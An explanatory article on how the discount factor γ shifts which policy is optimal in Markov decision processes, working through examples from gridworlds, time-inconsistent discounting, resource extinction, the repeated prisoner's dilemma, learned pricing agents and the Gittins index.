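# How the Discount Factor Changes Which Behavior Is Optimal

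## What does a discount factor do to an agent's choices?

A discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a delayed reward counts. It is used in economics, operations research and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9, so 10 points count as 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. An agent, meaning whatever makes the choices, is patient if its γ is close to 1 and impatient if its γ is well below 1.

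Two agents with the same environment and rewards can have different optimal behavior solely because their discount factors, γ, differ. A three-state example introduces most of the small amount of formalism needed to work out when this happens.

### A decision process with one decision in it

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), and rewards, which are numbers. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

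Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise that illustrates the effect of the discount factor. It has three states, which we can call Home, Left and Right. Going left from Home earns an immediate reward of 1, and the trip back earns 0. Going right earns 0, and the trip back earns 2. At Left and Right, the agent can only return Home, where it chooses again, and this repeats forever. Every transition is deterministic.

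A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent has a choice only at Home, so there are two policies that never randomize: always go left, or always go right. Going right earns twice as much per round trip, but its 2 points come one step later than the 1 point on the left.

Other tasks end, and one run of such a task is called an episode. The state that ends it is a terminal state, after which the agent receives no more reward. The exercise has a one-off version of this kind, in which the agent either takes 1 point now and stops, or waits one step, takes 2 points and stops.

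### Adding up delayed rewards

To compare policies, the agent needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. That number is the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the reward that follows the very next action, R₂ is the reward one step after that, and so on. Each reward is multiplied by γ raised to the number of steps it comes after R₁, so R₁ has full weight. At γ = 0, all later rewards have zero weight. At γ = 1, the return is the unweighted sum of the rewards, which works for a task that ends but can be infinite for one that doesn't.

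A steady reward of 1 point per step, forever, has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses the same quantity as an "effective horizon", a rough measure of how many steps ahead matter to the agent. It is rough because rewards at that distance still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of its weight.

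When outcomes are random, the agent compares expected returns, which are averages weighted by probability. A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy. A policy is optimal if its expected return from every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, and all its optimal policies share the same value function. Because the return depends on γ, optimality is always defined for a given γ.

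### Setting two returns equal

In the one-off version of the exercise, taking the point now has a return of 1, and waiting has a return of 2γ. The two returns are equal at γ = 0.5. The agent should take the single point if γ is lower and wait if γ is higher, and at exactly 0.5 both policies are optimal. A value of γ at which the set of optimal policies changes, such as 0.5 here, is called a switching point.

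The endless version looks harder, but the answer is the same. Always going left brings 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ²). Always going right brings 0, 2, 0, 2, …, which adds up to 2γ/(1 − γ²). The denominators cancel when the two are set equal, and 1 = 2γ is left over. At the three values of γ that Sutton and Barto ask about, the returns from Home are:

| γ | Always left | Always right | Optimal |
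|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | both |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 | right |

The same method works when rewards are uncertain. Suppose the 2 points in the one-off version arrive only 80% of the time. Waiting then has an expected return of 1.6γ, so the switching point rises to 0.625. If the points arrive less than half the time, waiting isn't worthwhile at any γ.

Writing each policy's return as a function of γ and setting two returns equal gives the exact γ at which the policies tie, while a table of sample values gives only a range. One small MDP in the paper by Samiei and colleagues offers 10 points immediately on the left or a distant jackpot on the right. They tabulate the returns at γ intervals of 0.1 and put the switch at γ = 0.5. However, their values for the jackpot branch fit the formula 200γ⁴, and solving 200γ⁴ = 10 gives γ ≈ 0.473. At γ = 0.5, the jackpot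 branch already has the higher return, 12.5 compared with 10.

In their other example, the left branch again gives a reward of 10 at once, while the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch's return is 50γ − 50γ², which equals 10 at γ ≈ 0.276 and γ ≈ 0.724. Going right is optimal only when γ is between these values. A very impatient agent gives little weight to the delayed 50, and for a very patient agent the later loss cancels nearly all of the gain.

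An example in a well-known survey of the field shows how close to a switching point an ordinary choice of γ can fall. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment with three possible first actions, whose returns at γ = 0.9 are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5. These figures correspond to three endless loops:

- 2 points per step after a delay of two steps, with a return of 2γ²/(1 − γ);
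- 10 points per step after five steps, with a return of 10γ⁵/(1 − γ);
- 11 points per step after six steps, with a return of 11γ⁶/(1 − γ).

The 2-point loop and the 10-point loop tie when γ³ = 0.2, or γ ≈ 0.585. The 10-point loop and the 11-point loop tie at γ = 10/11, or about 0.909, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.91 changes the best choice from the 10-point loop to the 11-point loop. Kaelbling and colleagues also try γ = 0.2, where the 2-point loop is best by a wide margin. They advise choosing the measure of optimality and its parameters carefully.

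### The Bellman optimality equation

Comparing policies one by one soon becomes hopeless. An MDP with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ policies that never randomize, which is more than a million trillion trillion. The Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, replaces that comparison with one condition per state:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

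V(s) is the best expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. The operator maxₐ takes the highest value over all actions a available in s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and Σ sums over all possible next states. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. The expression in brackets adds this immediate reward to the best expected return from s′, which γ scales down because it starts one step later.

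The higher powers of γ no longer appear in the formula, but V(s′) still includes them. It contains γ times the value of the state after s′, which in turn contains γ times the value of the following state, and so on.

For the exercise the equation can be solved by hand. The values at the two outer states are V(Left) = γV(Home) and V(Right) = 2 + γV(Home). Home is where the choice is, so

V(Home) = max{1 + γV(Left), γV(Right)}.

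Substituting the outer values gives V(Home) = max{1, 2γ} + γ²V(Home). The choice again depends on whether 1 or 2γ is larger, but this derivation doesn't require summing an infinite series. At γ = 0.9, V(Home) = 9.47. Going left once and choosing optimally afterward gives 8.67, so the agent loses 0.8 points by making one wrong turn.

For a finite MDP and any γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution V. Once V is known, we can find an optimal policy by choosing, in each state, any action that achieves the maximum. Looking one step ahead is enough because V(s′) already includes everything that happens later. Changing γ changes V but doesn't always change which action achieves the maximum. In the exercise, raising γ from 0.6 to 0.9 increases every value and leaves the best action the same.

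### Why γ is not just a matter of scale

Unlike changing γ, multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c can't change the ranking of policies, because it multiplies every policy's return by c too. In the one-off choice, rewards of 100 and 200 points instead of 1 and 2 give 100 = 200γ, so the switching point is still 0.5. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) proves the general case using the Bellman equation, although the same lemma's further claim about adding a constant to every reward can fail when episodes end. A negative c reverses the ranking, and c = 0 makes all policies tie.

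Lowering γ reduces the weight of later rewards by a larger proportion than that of earlier ones. If γ drops from 0.8 to 0.4, an immediate reward keeps its full weight, a reward one step away loses half, a reward two steps away loses three quarters, and a reward three steps away loses seven eighths. Early rewards then count for more relative to late ones, so the optimal policy may change.

Lowering the discount factor γ makes an agent less patient, but it can also make a longer, safer route optimal. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, study a grid of 300 by 150 cells in which a stretch of cliff separates the start from the goal. After each action, wind has a 0.5% chance of pushing the agent downward, toward the cliff. A fall brings a large penalty and sends the agent back to the start. At low γ, the optimal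 route is a long detour well away from the cliff. The route gets shorter and riskier as γ rises.

The routes differ because the reward is much farther away than a possible fall. At γ = 0.99, the agents that Zhou and colleagues trained took a 28-step path. A reward 28 steps away keeps about three quarters of its weight at that γ. At γ = 0.5 it keeps about four billionths, while a fall in the next step or two would still count heavily. An agent with γ = 0.5 therefore has almost nothing to gain by reaching the reward and a good deal to lose by falling. Incomplete training can't explain the difference, because Zhou and colleagues computed the routes by dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation directly.

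So optimal behavior depends on γ as well as on the states, actions, transitions and rewards. Researchers disagree about whether γ is properly part of the task. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says it ideally should be, but notes that a lower γ often makes training more stable. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that when γ changes, suitably changing the rewards can preserve the optimal policies.

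### Where discounting comes from, and three ways to read it

Economists usually trace exponential discounting to Paul Samuelson's 1937 article "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction a person gets from income, and that choices over time were a means to that end. He weighted satisfaction at time t by e^(−πt), where π is a constant rate. If a step lasts one unit of time, this is the same as using γ = e^(−π).

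When the discount rate is constant, the choice between two given rewards depends only on the time between them. Someone who discounts this way and is indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 euros in a year must also be indifferent between 1,000 euros in five years and 1,100 euros in six. The same is true in every MDP with a fixed γ.

Researchers began applying discounting to sequential decisions around 1960. In "Discrete dynamic programming" (1962), the mathematician David Blackwell imagined someone who observes a system once a day, chooses an action and receives an income. A unit of income n days ahead is worth βⁿ, where β is the discount factor now usually written γ. Blackwell credited Ronald Howard's 1960 book with solving this problem for β below 1. He found the case β = 1 substantially harder and treated it as the limit of the discounted case as β approaches 1.

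Kaelbling and colleagues list three interpretations of γ, and the algebra is the same under each. First, γ can express a time preference, like an interest rate. With γ = 0.95, 95 points now are worth the same as 100 points one step later. Second, 1 − γ can be the probability that each step is the last. Two points one step away then have an expected value of 2γ, because the agent may never get to collect them. Third, γ can be a mathematical convenience, since any γ below 1 keeps the return of an endless task finite if the rewards are bounded.

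## When does an agent take a small early reward over a large late one?

Suppose an agent can take a reward r now or a larger reward R after k more steps, and nothing else differs between the two options. Waiting has a return of γᵏR, so the agent should wait if γᵏR is greater than r. Rearranged, the condition is

γ > (r/R)^(1/k)

The choice between 1 point now and 2 points a step later was the case k = 1, with a switching point of 1/2. For 1 point against 10, the switching point rises quickly with the delay:

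| Extra steps, k | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent waits if γ exceeds | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.955 | 0.977 |

Solving for k instead gives the longest worthwhile wait at a given γ, which is ln(R/r) / ln(1/γ). At γ = 0.9, an agent waits up to 21 steps for a tenfold reward and up to 43 for a hundredfold reward. The limit grows with the logarithm of R/r, so each further factor of ten adds only about 22 steps. At γ = 0.99, the limit for a tenfold reward is 229 steps.

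The exam problem *MDPs and RL* has a corridor with an exit worth 1 point one move to the agent's left and an exit worth 10 points three moves to its right. The agent collects the points with a separate exit action, so both rewards are delayed and the returns are γ and 10γ³. One factor of γ cancels, so going right is optimal if γ is at least 1/√10, or about 0.316.

The switching point also depends on the agent's position. *Discount factor influence to policy estimation analysis* (Kostlivá, Straka and Švarný) uses a row of four cells, A to D, with exits worth 10 at A and 6 at D, and subtracts 1 point per move. From B, which is next to the better exit, going left is optimal at any γ above 0. From C, the near exit returns −1 + 6γ and the far one returns −1 − γ + 10γ², which are equal at γ = 0.7. Without the move penalty, they would be equal at γ = 0.6. The penalty raises the switching point because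 the longer route takes one more move.

### A grid with two exits and a cliff

Distance and danger come together in a well-known teaching exercise from the University of California, Berkeley. DeNero and Klein, in *Project 3*, ask students to find settings that make an agent prefer a particular exit by a particular route. The layout, from the code in DeNero and Klein's *gridworld.py*, is a five-by-five grid, where S is the start and # is a wall:

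```
  .    .    .    .    .
  .    #    .    .    .
  .    #   +1    #   +10
  S    .    .    .    .
-10  -10  -10  -10  -10
```

The bottom row is the cliff. The agent can go along its edge, which takes 3 moves to the close exit and 5 to the distant one, or around by the top, which takes 7 moves to the close exit and 9 to the distant one. Students can set γ, the noise, and the living reward, which is a constant reward on every step until the episode ends. At noise 0.2, a move goes as intended 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, so a move east along the edge can slip into the cliff, but a move north can't.

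With no noise and no living reward, the path along the edge is safe and the path over the top is only longer, so changing γ can change only which exit the agent takes. The distant exit is two moves farther than the near one, so the switching point is again γ = 0.316.

Abbeel's (2019) lecture slides, *Markov Decision Processes and Exact Solution Methods*, match each of the four routes to a combination of γ and noise. In these pairs, γ determines the exit and noise determines the path, but that isn't true in general. If the noise is small enough, changing γ alone can produce all four routes. The last column below comes from solving the Bellman equation for this grid with a noise of 0.01 and no living reward.

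| Route | Moves | Abbeel's settings | γ at noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close exit, by the top | 7 | γ = 0.1, noise 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Close exit, along the cliff | 3 | γ = 0.1, noise 0 | 0.3 |
| Distant exit, along the cliff | 5 | γ = 0.99, noise 0 | 0.9 |
| Distant exit, by the top | 9 | γ = 0.99, noise 0.5 | 0.999 |

At this noise level, the route changes at γ ≈ 0.25, 0.33 and 0.99. The agent avoids the cliff when it is very impatient, risks it over a wide middle range of γ, and avoids it again when it is very patient.

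The two cautious policies are optimal for different reasons. Each step east along the edge has a 0.5% chance of ending in a fall. At γ = 0.2, the close exit is worth only 0.2³ = 0.008 from the start, less than the expected loss of 0.2 × 10 × 0.005 = 0.01 from a fall on the first move, so the agent would lose on average by taking the edge. At γ = 0.9, the distant exit is worth about 5.9 by the edge and 3.9 by the top, before allowing for noise. The risk of falling lowers the edge route's value by only about 0.3, so the edge is still better. At γ = 0.999, the top route is better because its four extra moves lower its value by just 0.04, while the risk of falling lowers the edge route's value by about 0.4. In the larger windy grid that Zhou and colleagues studied, routes became shorter and riskier as γ rose. Routes in the Berkeley grid also become shorter and riskier at γ = 0.25, but they become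 longer and safer again at 0.99.

Abbeel gives γ = 0.1 and noise 0.5 as the setting for reaching the close exit by the top, but on the layout above, the exact optimal policy for those values takes the short path beside the cliff. The agent pushes north against the wall along that path and lets the noise move it sideways. If it moves north from the start cell, it comes back down. Because a northward move never slips south, the agent eventually reaches the close exit without any risk of falling.

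The fifth behavior in the exercise is never leaving the grid. With no living reward, this isn't optimal for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, because walking safely to an exit has a positive return and wandering forever has a return of 0. Making it optimal requires a positive living reward, such as 2 points per step, which gives a discounted return of 20 at γ = 0.9 if the agent never exits.

### A discount factor belongs to a step length

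Here k is a number of steps, and the designer usually decides how long a step lasts. A robot's controller might choose an action ten or forty times a second. If the designer changes that rate but not γ, the agent will discount a reward that is a given number of seconds away by a different amount.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can have 1 point now or 10 points after 10 steps. The late reward is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349, so waiting is worth 3.49 points and the agent waits. If each step is split into four and γ stays at 0.9, the late reward has the same size and arrives at the same time, but it is now 40 steps away. It is multiplied by 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0148, so waiting is worth 0.148 points and the agent takes the 1 point now.

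Taking the fourth root of the discount factor corrects this. With γ = 0.9^(1/4) ≈ 0.974, four short steps discount as much as one long step did, and the 40-step wait again has a weight of 0.349. In general, if the new step lasts δ old steps, the new discount factor should be the old one raised to the power δ. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) includes this rule in its definition of a task with short steps. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) applies it even to the baseline agents that get no other adjustment for step length, "to prevent unfair shortsightedness".

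Both papers also multiply rewards by the step length. This is right for rewards that accrue at a rate, since one point per second is a quarter of a point per quarter-second step. It would be wrong for a one-off prize, whose size doesn't depend on the step length. In a task with both kinds of reward, scaling both or neither can change the optimal policy even if γ is correct, because with quarter-second steps the running rewards would count four times as much as they should relative to the prize.

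*An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the usual return gives the first reward full weight, even though that reward arrives at the end of the first step. A matching approximation of continuous time would already discount it. If all steps have the same length, this difference multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

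### Why discounting favors an uncertain date

If the date of the late reward is random rather than known, its value to an agent that maximizes expected discounted reward depends on the spread of possible dates as well as the average delay.

At γ = 0.9, a sure delay of 10 steps multiplies a reward by 0.349. A gamble with equal chances of no delay and a 20-step delay has the same average delay, but it multiplies the reward by (1 + 0.9²⁰)/2 = 0.561, as much as a sure delay of about 5.5 steps. The agent would give up more than a third of the reward to replace the sure 10-step delay with the gamble.

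This happens because the curve γᵗ is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening. Receiving the reward 10 steps early raises its weight from 0.349 to 1, a gain of 0.651, while receiving it 10 steps late lowers the weight to 0.122, a loss of only 0.227. Jensen's inequality gives the general result that the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average input. The effect is strong here because the delays are long compared with the agent's horizon. At γ = 0.99, the same two options are nearly tied, with weights of 0.904 and 0.909.

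The agent's attitude to uncertain timing comes entirely from γ, and whoever chose γ may not have meant to set that attitude. The agent is risk-neutral about the size of a reward, so it is indifferent between 10 points for sure and an even chance of 0 or 20 points on the same date.

Discounting predicts that people will prefer a random payment date to a sure one with the same average delay, but most people don't behave this way. In *Time Lotteries* (2014), DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues gave 197 people choices between payments of the same size at different dates, with real money at stake. One question offered $15 in two weeks, or $15 at a random date with the same average delay (one week with probability 0.75 and five weeks with probability 0.25). In the long-delay version of the experiment, 66% chose the sure date in the first question, and only 2.9% chose the more spread-out option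 in all five questions. In the short-delay version, these figures were 56% and 9.9%. Discounting predicts a stronger preference for random dates when delays are longer, but the results showed the opposite. Few people consistently preferred certainty either. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) notes that 84.7% of the long-delay group made some choices of each kind.

Replacing γᵗ with another common discount function still leaves the agent preferring an uncertain date to a sure one with the same average, since those functions are convex too. DeJarnette and colleagues instead apply a further function φ to the discounted value before averaging. If φ is the logarithm, the transformed value is linear in t and the agent is indifferent to the spread of dates. If φ is more concave than the logarithm, the agent prefers the sure date. But such an agent must sometimes prefer an even chance of "small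 prize early, large prize late" to an even chance of "large prize early, small prize late", which seems odd for an impatient agent. DeJarnette and colleagues prove that this conflict between preferring sure dates and preferring the larger prize early arises in a very broad class of models.

### Does the agent keep to its plan?

An agent that plans to wait for a larger reward may get a chance to reconsider when the smaller one is close. With a constant γ, it will still choose to wait unless new information changes its mind. The delay shared by both rewards scales their returns by the same factor, so the only delay that affects the choice is the time between them, as in Samuelson's model.

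Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. No constant daily discount factor γ fits both choices, because someone with γ above 100/110 (about 0.909) should wait in both cases and someone with a lower γ should wait in neither.

Hyperbolic discounting can fit a person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + κt), where κ is a positive constant. With κ = 0.2 per day, the distant payments are worth 100/7 = 14.3 and 110/7.2 = 15.3, so the person plans to wait. When the smaller payment is due, the values are 100 and 110/1.2 = 91.7, so the person takes the $100. The two options tie when the smaller payment is 5 days away, and the person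 prefers the $100 from then on. Waiting an extra day is better only if that day multiplies the weight by more than 100/110 = 0.909. The first day of delay multiplies it by 0.833, and the 31st by 0.972.

When the weight w(t) depends only on the delay t, every kind of discounting except constant-γ can reverse a plan, including hyperbolic discounting. Lattimore and Hutter credit this result to the economist Robert Strotz (1955). If two rewards tie when they are t and t + 1 steps away, the later reward must be w(t)/w(t + 1) times the earlier one. After one step, the delays are t − 1 and t, so the tie survives only if w(t − 1)/w(t) is the same number. Since this has to hold at every t, each step of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor, γ.

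Lattimore and Hutter extend the result to weights that also depend on the agent's age. Plans are stable exactly when the agent's later weights are proportional to its initial weights for the same steps. For example, an agent that fully counts all rewards before step 100 and ignores everything afterward has stable plans, because its cutoff is fixed. If an agent always counts only the current step and the next one, its plans can change because the cutoff moves forward with each step.

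A moving cutoff can leave an agent with no reward at all. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can stop and collect a reward at any time, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The two-step agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, planning to stop then. At the next step it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 later and waits again, and it continues this way forever. An agent with γ = 0.9 values stopping after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so it plans to stop after two steps and does. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small departures from consistency cause only small losses, so rounding errors in γ don't cause this kind of failure.

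### When γ itself changes

A γ that changes over time can also cause reversals, even if the agent discounts at a constant rate within each plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0, the agent has γ = 0.95, values the options at 85.7 and 89.6, and plans to take the larger reward. At step 1, its γ has dropped to 0.75 and the values are 56.3 and 46.4, so it now prefers the smaller reward. The preference reverses because γ has fallen below the switching point, which is 0.909 at both steps.

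The agent can abandon its plan because it revalues the whole future with its new γ. If it had instead fixed a weight for each later step at step 0 and never changed those weights, it would meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition and stick to its plan, even if it discounted some steps more heavily than others.

An agent that knows its γ will change has a harder problem because it can't assume it will carry out the plan it now prefers. Gan and colleagues treat each time step as a separate player with its own γ. They look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player in any state could do better by changing only its own choice.

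Their three-state example shows how this differs from ordinary optimization. In the starting state, the optimal action is to stay if γ is always 0.1 and to move to the second state if γ is always 0.8. The optimal actions in the other two states are the same for both values. If γ is instead 0.1 for the first decision and 0.8 for all later ones, the first player would prefer to stay only if later players also stayed. But the next player would move to the second state, for an immediate reward of 0. The first player therefore moves to the third state, which brings 4 points immediately and 3 points on every later step. This action is the best reply to successors with different preferences, even though it isn't optimal in the starting state under either constant γ.

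Lattimore and Hutter proved that such an equilibrium always exists, but finding one can take a lot of computation. Gan and colleagues showed that even deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so in the worst cases the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For a constant γ, computing an optimal policy takes only polynomial time.

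## When does discounting make an investment not worth its cost?

An investment has a cost now and benefits later. Suppose an agent can pay c points now to receive b extra points on every later step, forever. The first benefit comes one step after the payment, so the benefits have a return of bγ + bγ² + bγ³ + …, which adds up to bγ/(1 − γ). Investing is worthwhile if this exceeds c, or equivalently if

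γ > c/(c + b)

With a cost of 10 and a benefit of 1 per step, the switching point is 10/11, or about 0.909. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the benefits at 9 and does not invest, while an agent with γ = 0.95 values them at 19 and invests. Economists usually write γ as 1/(1 + r), where r is an interest rate per step. The agent should then invest if r < b/c, meaning that its discount rate is lower than the investment's rate of return (here 10% per step).

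If the benefit lasts only n steps, the condition is bγ(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) > c. For a cost of 10 and a benefit of 1 per step, solving it numerically gives these switching points:

| Steps the benefit lasts | 10 | 11 | 15 | 20 | 50 | forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent invests if γ exceeds | never | 0.984 | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.910 | 0.909 |

If the benefit lasts ten steps, its undiscounted total only just equals the cost, so any γ below 1 makes the investment a loss. Extending the benefit beyond 50 steps hardly matters, because an agent near the switching point discounts a reward 50 steps away to less than 1% of its value.

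The risk of a breakdown works like extra impatience. If there is a 5% chance before each payment that the benefits stop for good, the agent discounts by 0.95γ instead of γ, and the switching point for an otherwise endless benefit rises to 0.957. If the chance is 10%, no γ is high enough to make the investment worthwhile. An investment that ends with a large cost, such as cleaning up a mine, may be worthwhile only for moderately patient agents.

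### Harvesting a species to extinction

Imagine the sole owner of a fish stock that would sell for 1,000 today and grows by a fraction g each year. The owner can sell all the fish now, or leave them in the water and sell only the growth, 1,000g, every year from next year on. Leaving the fish in the water is an investment that costs 1,000 and pays 1,000g per year, so the switching point is

γ = 1/(1 + g)

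For a stock that grows 5% a year, the break-even discount factor is about 0.952. The yearly income of 50 is worth 450 to an owner with γ = 0.9, who should sell everything, and 4,950 to an owner with γ = 0.99.

A real owner could also sell part of the stock, and real stocks grow more slowly as they get crowded. Suppose that s fish left after one year's fishing become s + gs(1 − s/M) fish by the next year, where M is the largest stock the water can support. Leaving one more fish costs the price of a fish now and brings back γ(1 + g − 2gs/M) times that price a year later. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives the best stock to leave:

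s/M = (1 + g − 1/γ)/(2g)

With g = 5%, the owner should leave 40% of the maximum stock at γ = 0.99, 19% at γ = 0.97 and none at γ = 0.952 or below. The threshold for extinction is still γ = 1/(1 + g), but the optimal stock now shrinks gradually to zero as γ falls to that threshold.

The mathematician Colin Clark made this argument famous in 1973. His paper *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* showed that exterminating a species can be the most profitable policy even for a single owner. The usual explanation for overfishing, that each boat takes what another would otherwise catch, doesn't apply to such an owner. For extermination to be the most profitable policy, the owner's discount rate has to be high enough relative to the species' maximum growth rate, and the last animals must sell for more than they cost to catch. The example above meets the second condition because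 catching fish is free. If fish become expensive to find as they get rare, even a very impatient owner stops before catching the last one.

Clark's argument is most worrying for slow-growing animals such as blue whales. A rising price can protect them, because it acts like extra growth. In the simple choice between selling all the fish and selling only the growth, selling everything is better when the discount factor is below a threshold. If the stock grows 5% a year, a price that rises 2% a year lowers that threshold from about 0.952 to 1/(1.05 × 1.02), or about 0.934.

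Comparing a species' growth rate with the discount rate doesn't always determine whether harvesting it to extinction is optimal. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser studied harvests whose net benefit isn't proportional to their size. They found that when the interest rate is above the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the initial stock is small. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) added a minimum viable stock, below which the species can't survive. In that case, harvesting a sufficiently small stock to extinction is optimal at any discount rate, however low.

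### Cooperating now to keep cooperation going

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is better in a single round, whatever the other player does.

Now suppose the game repeats forever against an opponent that plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the agent's first defection and defects from then on. Since the opponent follows a fixed rule, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with two states, before and after its first defection. Always cooperating has a return of 3/(1 − γ), and defecting right away has a return of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). These returns are equal at γ = 0.5.

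The investment rule gives the same switching point, 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2, because an agent that cooperates gives up 2 points now (3 instead of 5) and earns 2 more on each later step (3 instead of 1). If γ is the chance of another round, the agent should cooperate when that chance is greater than 1/2.

Sustaining cooperation takes more patience when the opponent is more forgiving. Tit for tat cooperates at first and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent can exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0, …, for a discounted return of 5/(1 − γ²). Cooperating every time is better only if γ is above 2/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, alternating is optimal, and below 1/4 the agent should always defect. Grim trigger supports cooperation at a lower γ because its punishment never ends.

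### Pricing algorithms and the discount factor

Two competing firms face a similar choice. Each could gain by undercutting the other today but may lose future profits if the other responds with low prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning agents would discover this on their own.

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps a table with an estimated return for every action in every state. After each action, the agent moves that action's estimate toward the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. Two such agents set prices in a simulated market, choosing from 15 prices between slightly below the competitive level and slightly above the monopoly level. Each agent could see only the two prices from the previous period. The agents tried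 prices at random at first and did so less and less over time. For each setting, they ran 1,000 sessions, nearly all of which continued until neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. With typical learning settings, this took about 850,000 periods.

A profit gain of 0% means the agents earned the profit of ordinary competition, and 100% means they earned the profit of a monopoly. At a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the average gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. Nobody had told the agents to collude, and they could communicate only through prices. If one agent cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones.

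Lowering γ reduced the profit gain smoothly, from over 80% to 16% at γ = 0.35. Even the 16% may overstate the collusion, since the competitive price wasn't among the 15 listed prices, and rounding it up would by itself produce a gain of nearly 12%. In theory, firms can sustain monopoly prices when γ is above about 0.40 if each punishes any price cut by pricing competitively forever. The learned prices began to fall well before γ got that low, and they didn't drop suddenly at the threshold.

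Below γ = 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly again. Future punishment can't explain this rise, because a lower γ gives it less weight. Calvano and colleagues suggest that γ also changes how fast a Q-learning agent learns. A lower γ gives the latest information more weight relative to old estimates, which can disrupt learning while the agents are still experimenting. The experiment therefore measures two effects together, since γ changes both the best strategy and the agent's chance of finding it.

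*Artificial Intelligence and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes) compared agents that learn only from the price they charged with agents that also work out what other prices would have earned. When the agents gave future profits no weight (γ = 0), the ones that considered other prices learned to price competitively. The ones that learned only from their own price could end up well above the competitive level, even though a high price can't be an investment when future profits don't count. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, attributed the difference to exploration. Their own agents explored at random, while those of Asker and colleagues explored mechanically, and the reply maintained that random exploration leads to real collusion.

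The 2020 experiment provides some direct evidence for that claim. In about half of the sessions at one representative setting, each agent's strategy was an exact best response to the other's along the path they followed. On average, the agents lost only about 0.2% of their return by not responding perfectly. Agents with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and they made only slightly more profit than the rounding of prices could explain.

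### Paying for information

Trying something new can also be an investment. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or "arms", that give either 1 point or nothing. It knows that one arm gives a point 60% of the time. It has never tried the other and considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, so it expects 0.5 points on average from the first pull of that arm. Trying the new arm once therefore means giving up 0.1 points in expectation, but if the new arm turns out to be better, the agent can keep using it.

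The standard tool for this problem is the Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins. An arm's index is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted pulls that the agent can get from that arm by choosing when to stop:

index = max E[Σ γᵗrₜ] / E[Σ γᵗ]

Here rₜ is the reward from the arm after t earlier pulls, both sums run until the agent stops, and the maximum is over all stopping rules that allow at least one pull. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, explain that always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal if the agent pulls one arm at a time and the idle arms don't change. This saves a lot of computation because the agent can calculate each arm's index separately. For an arm with a known success rate, the index is that rate.

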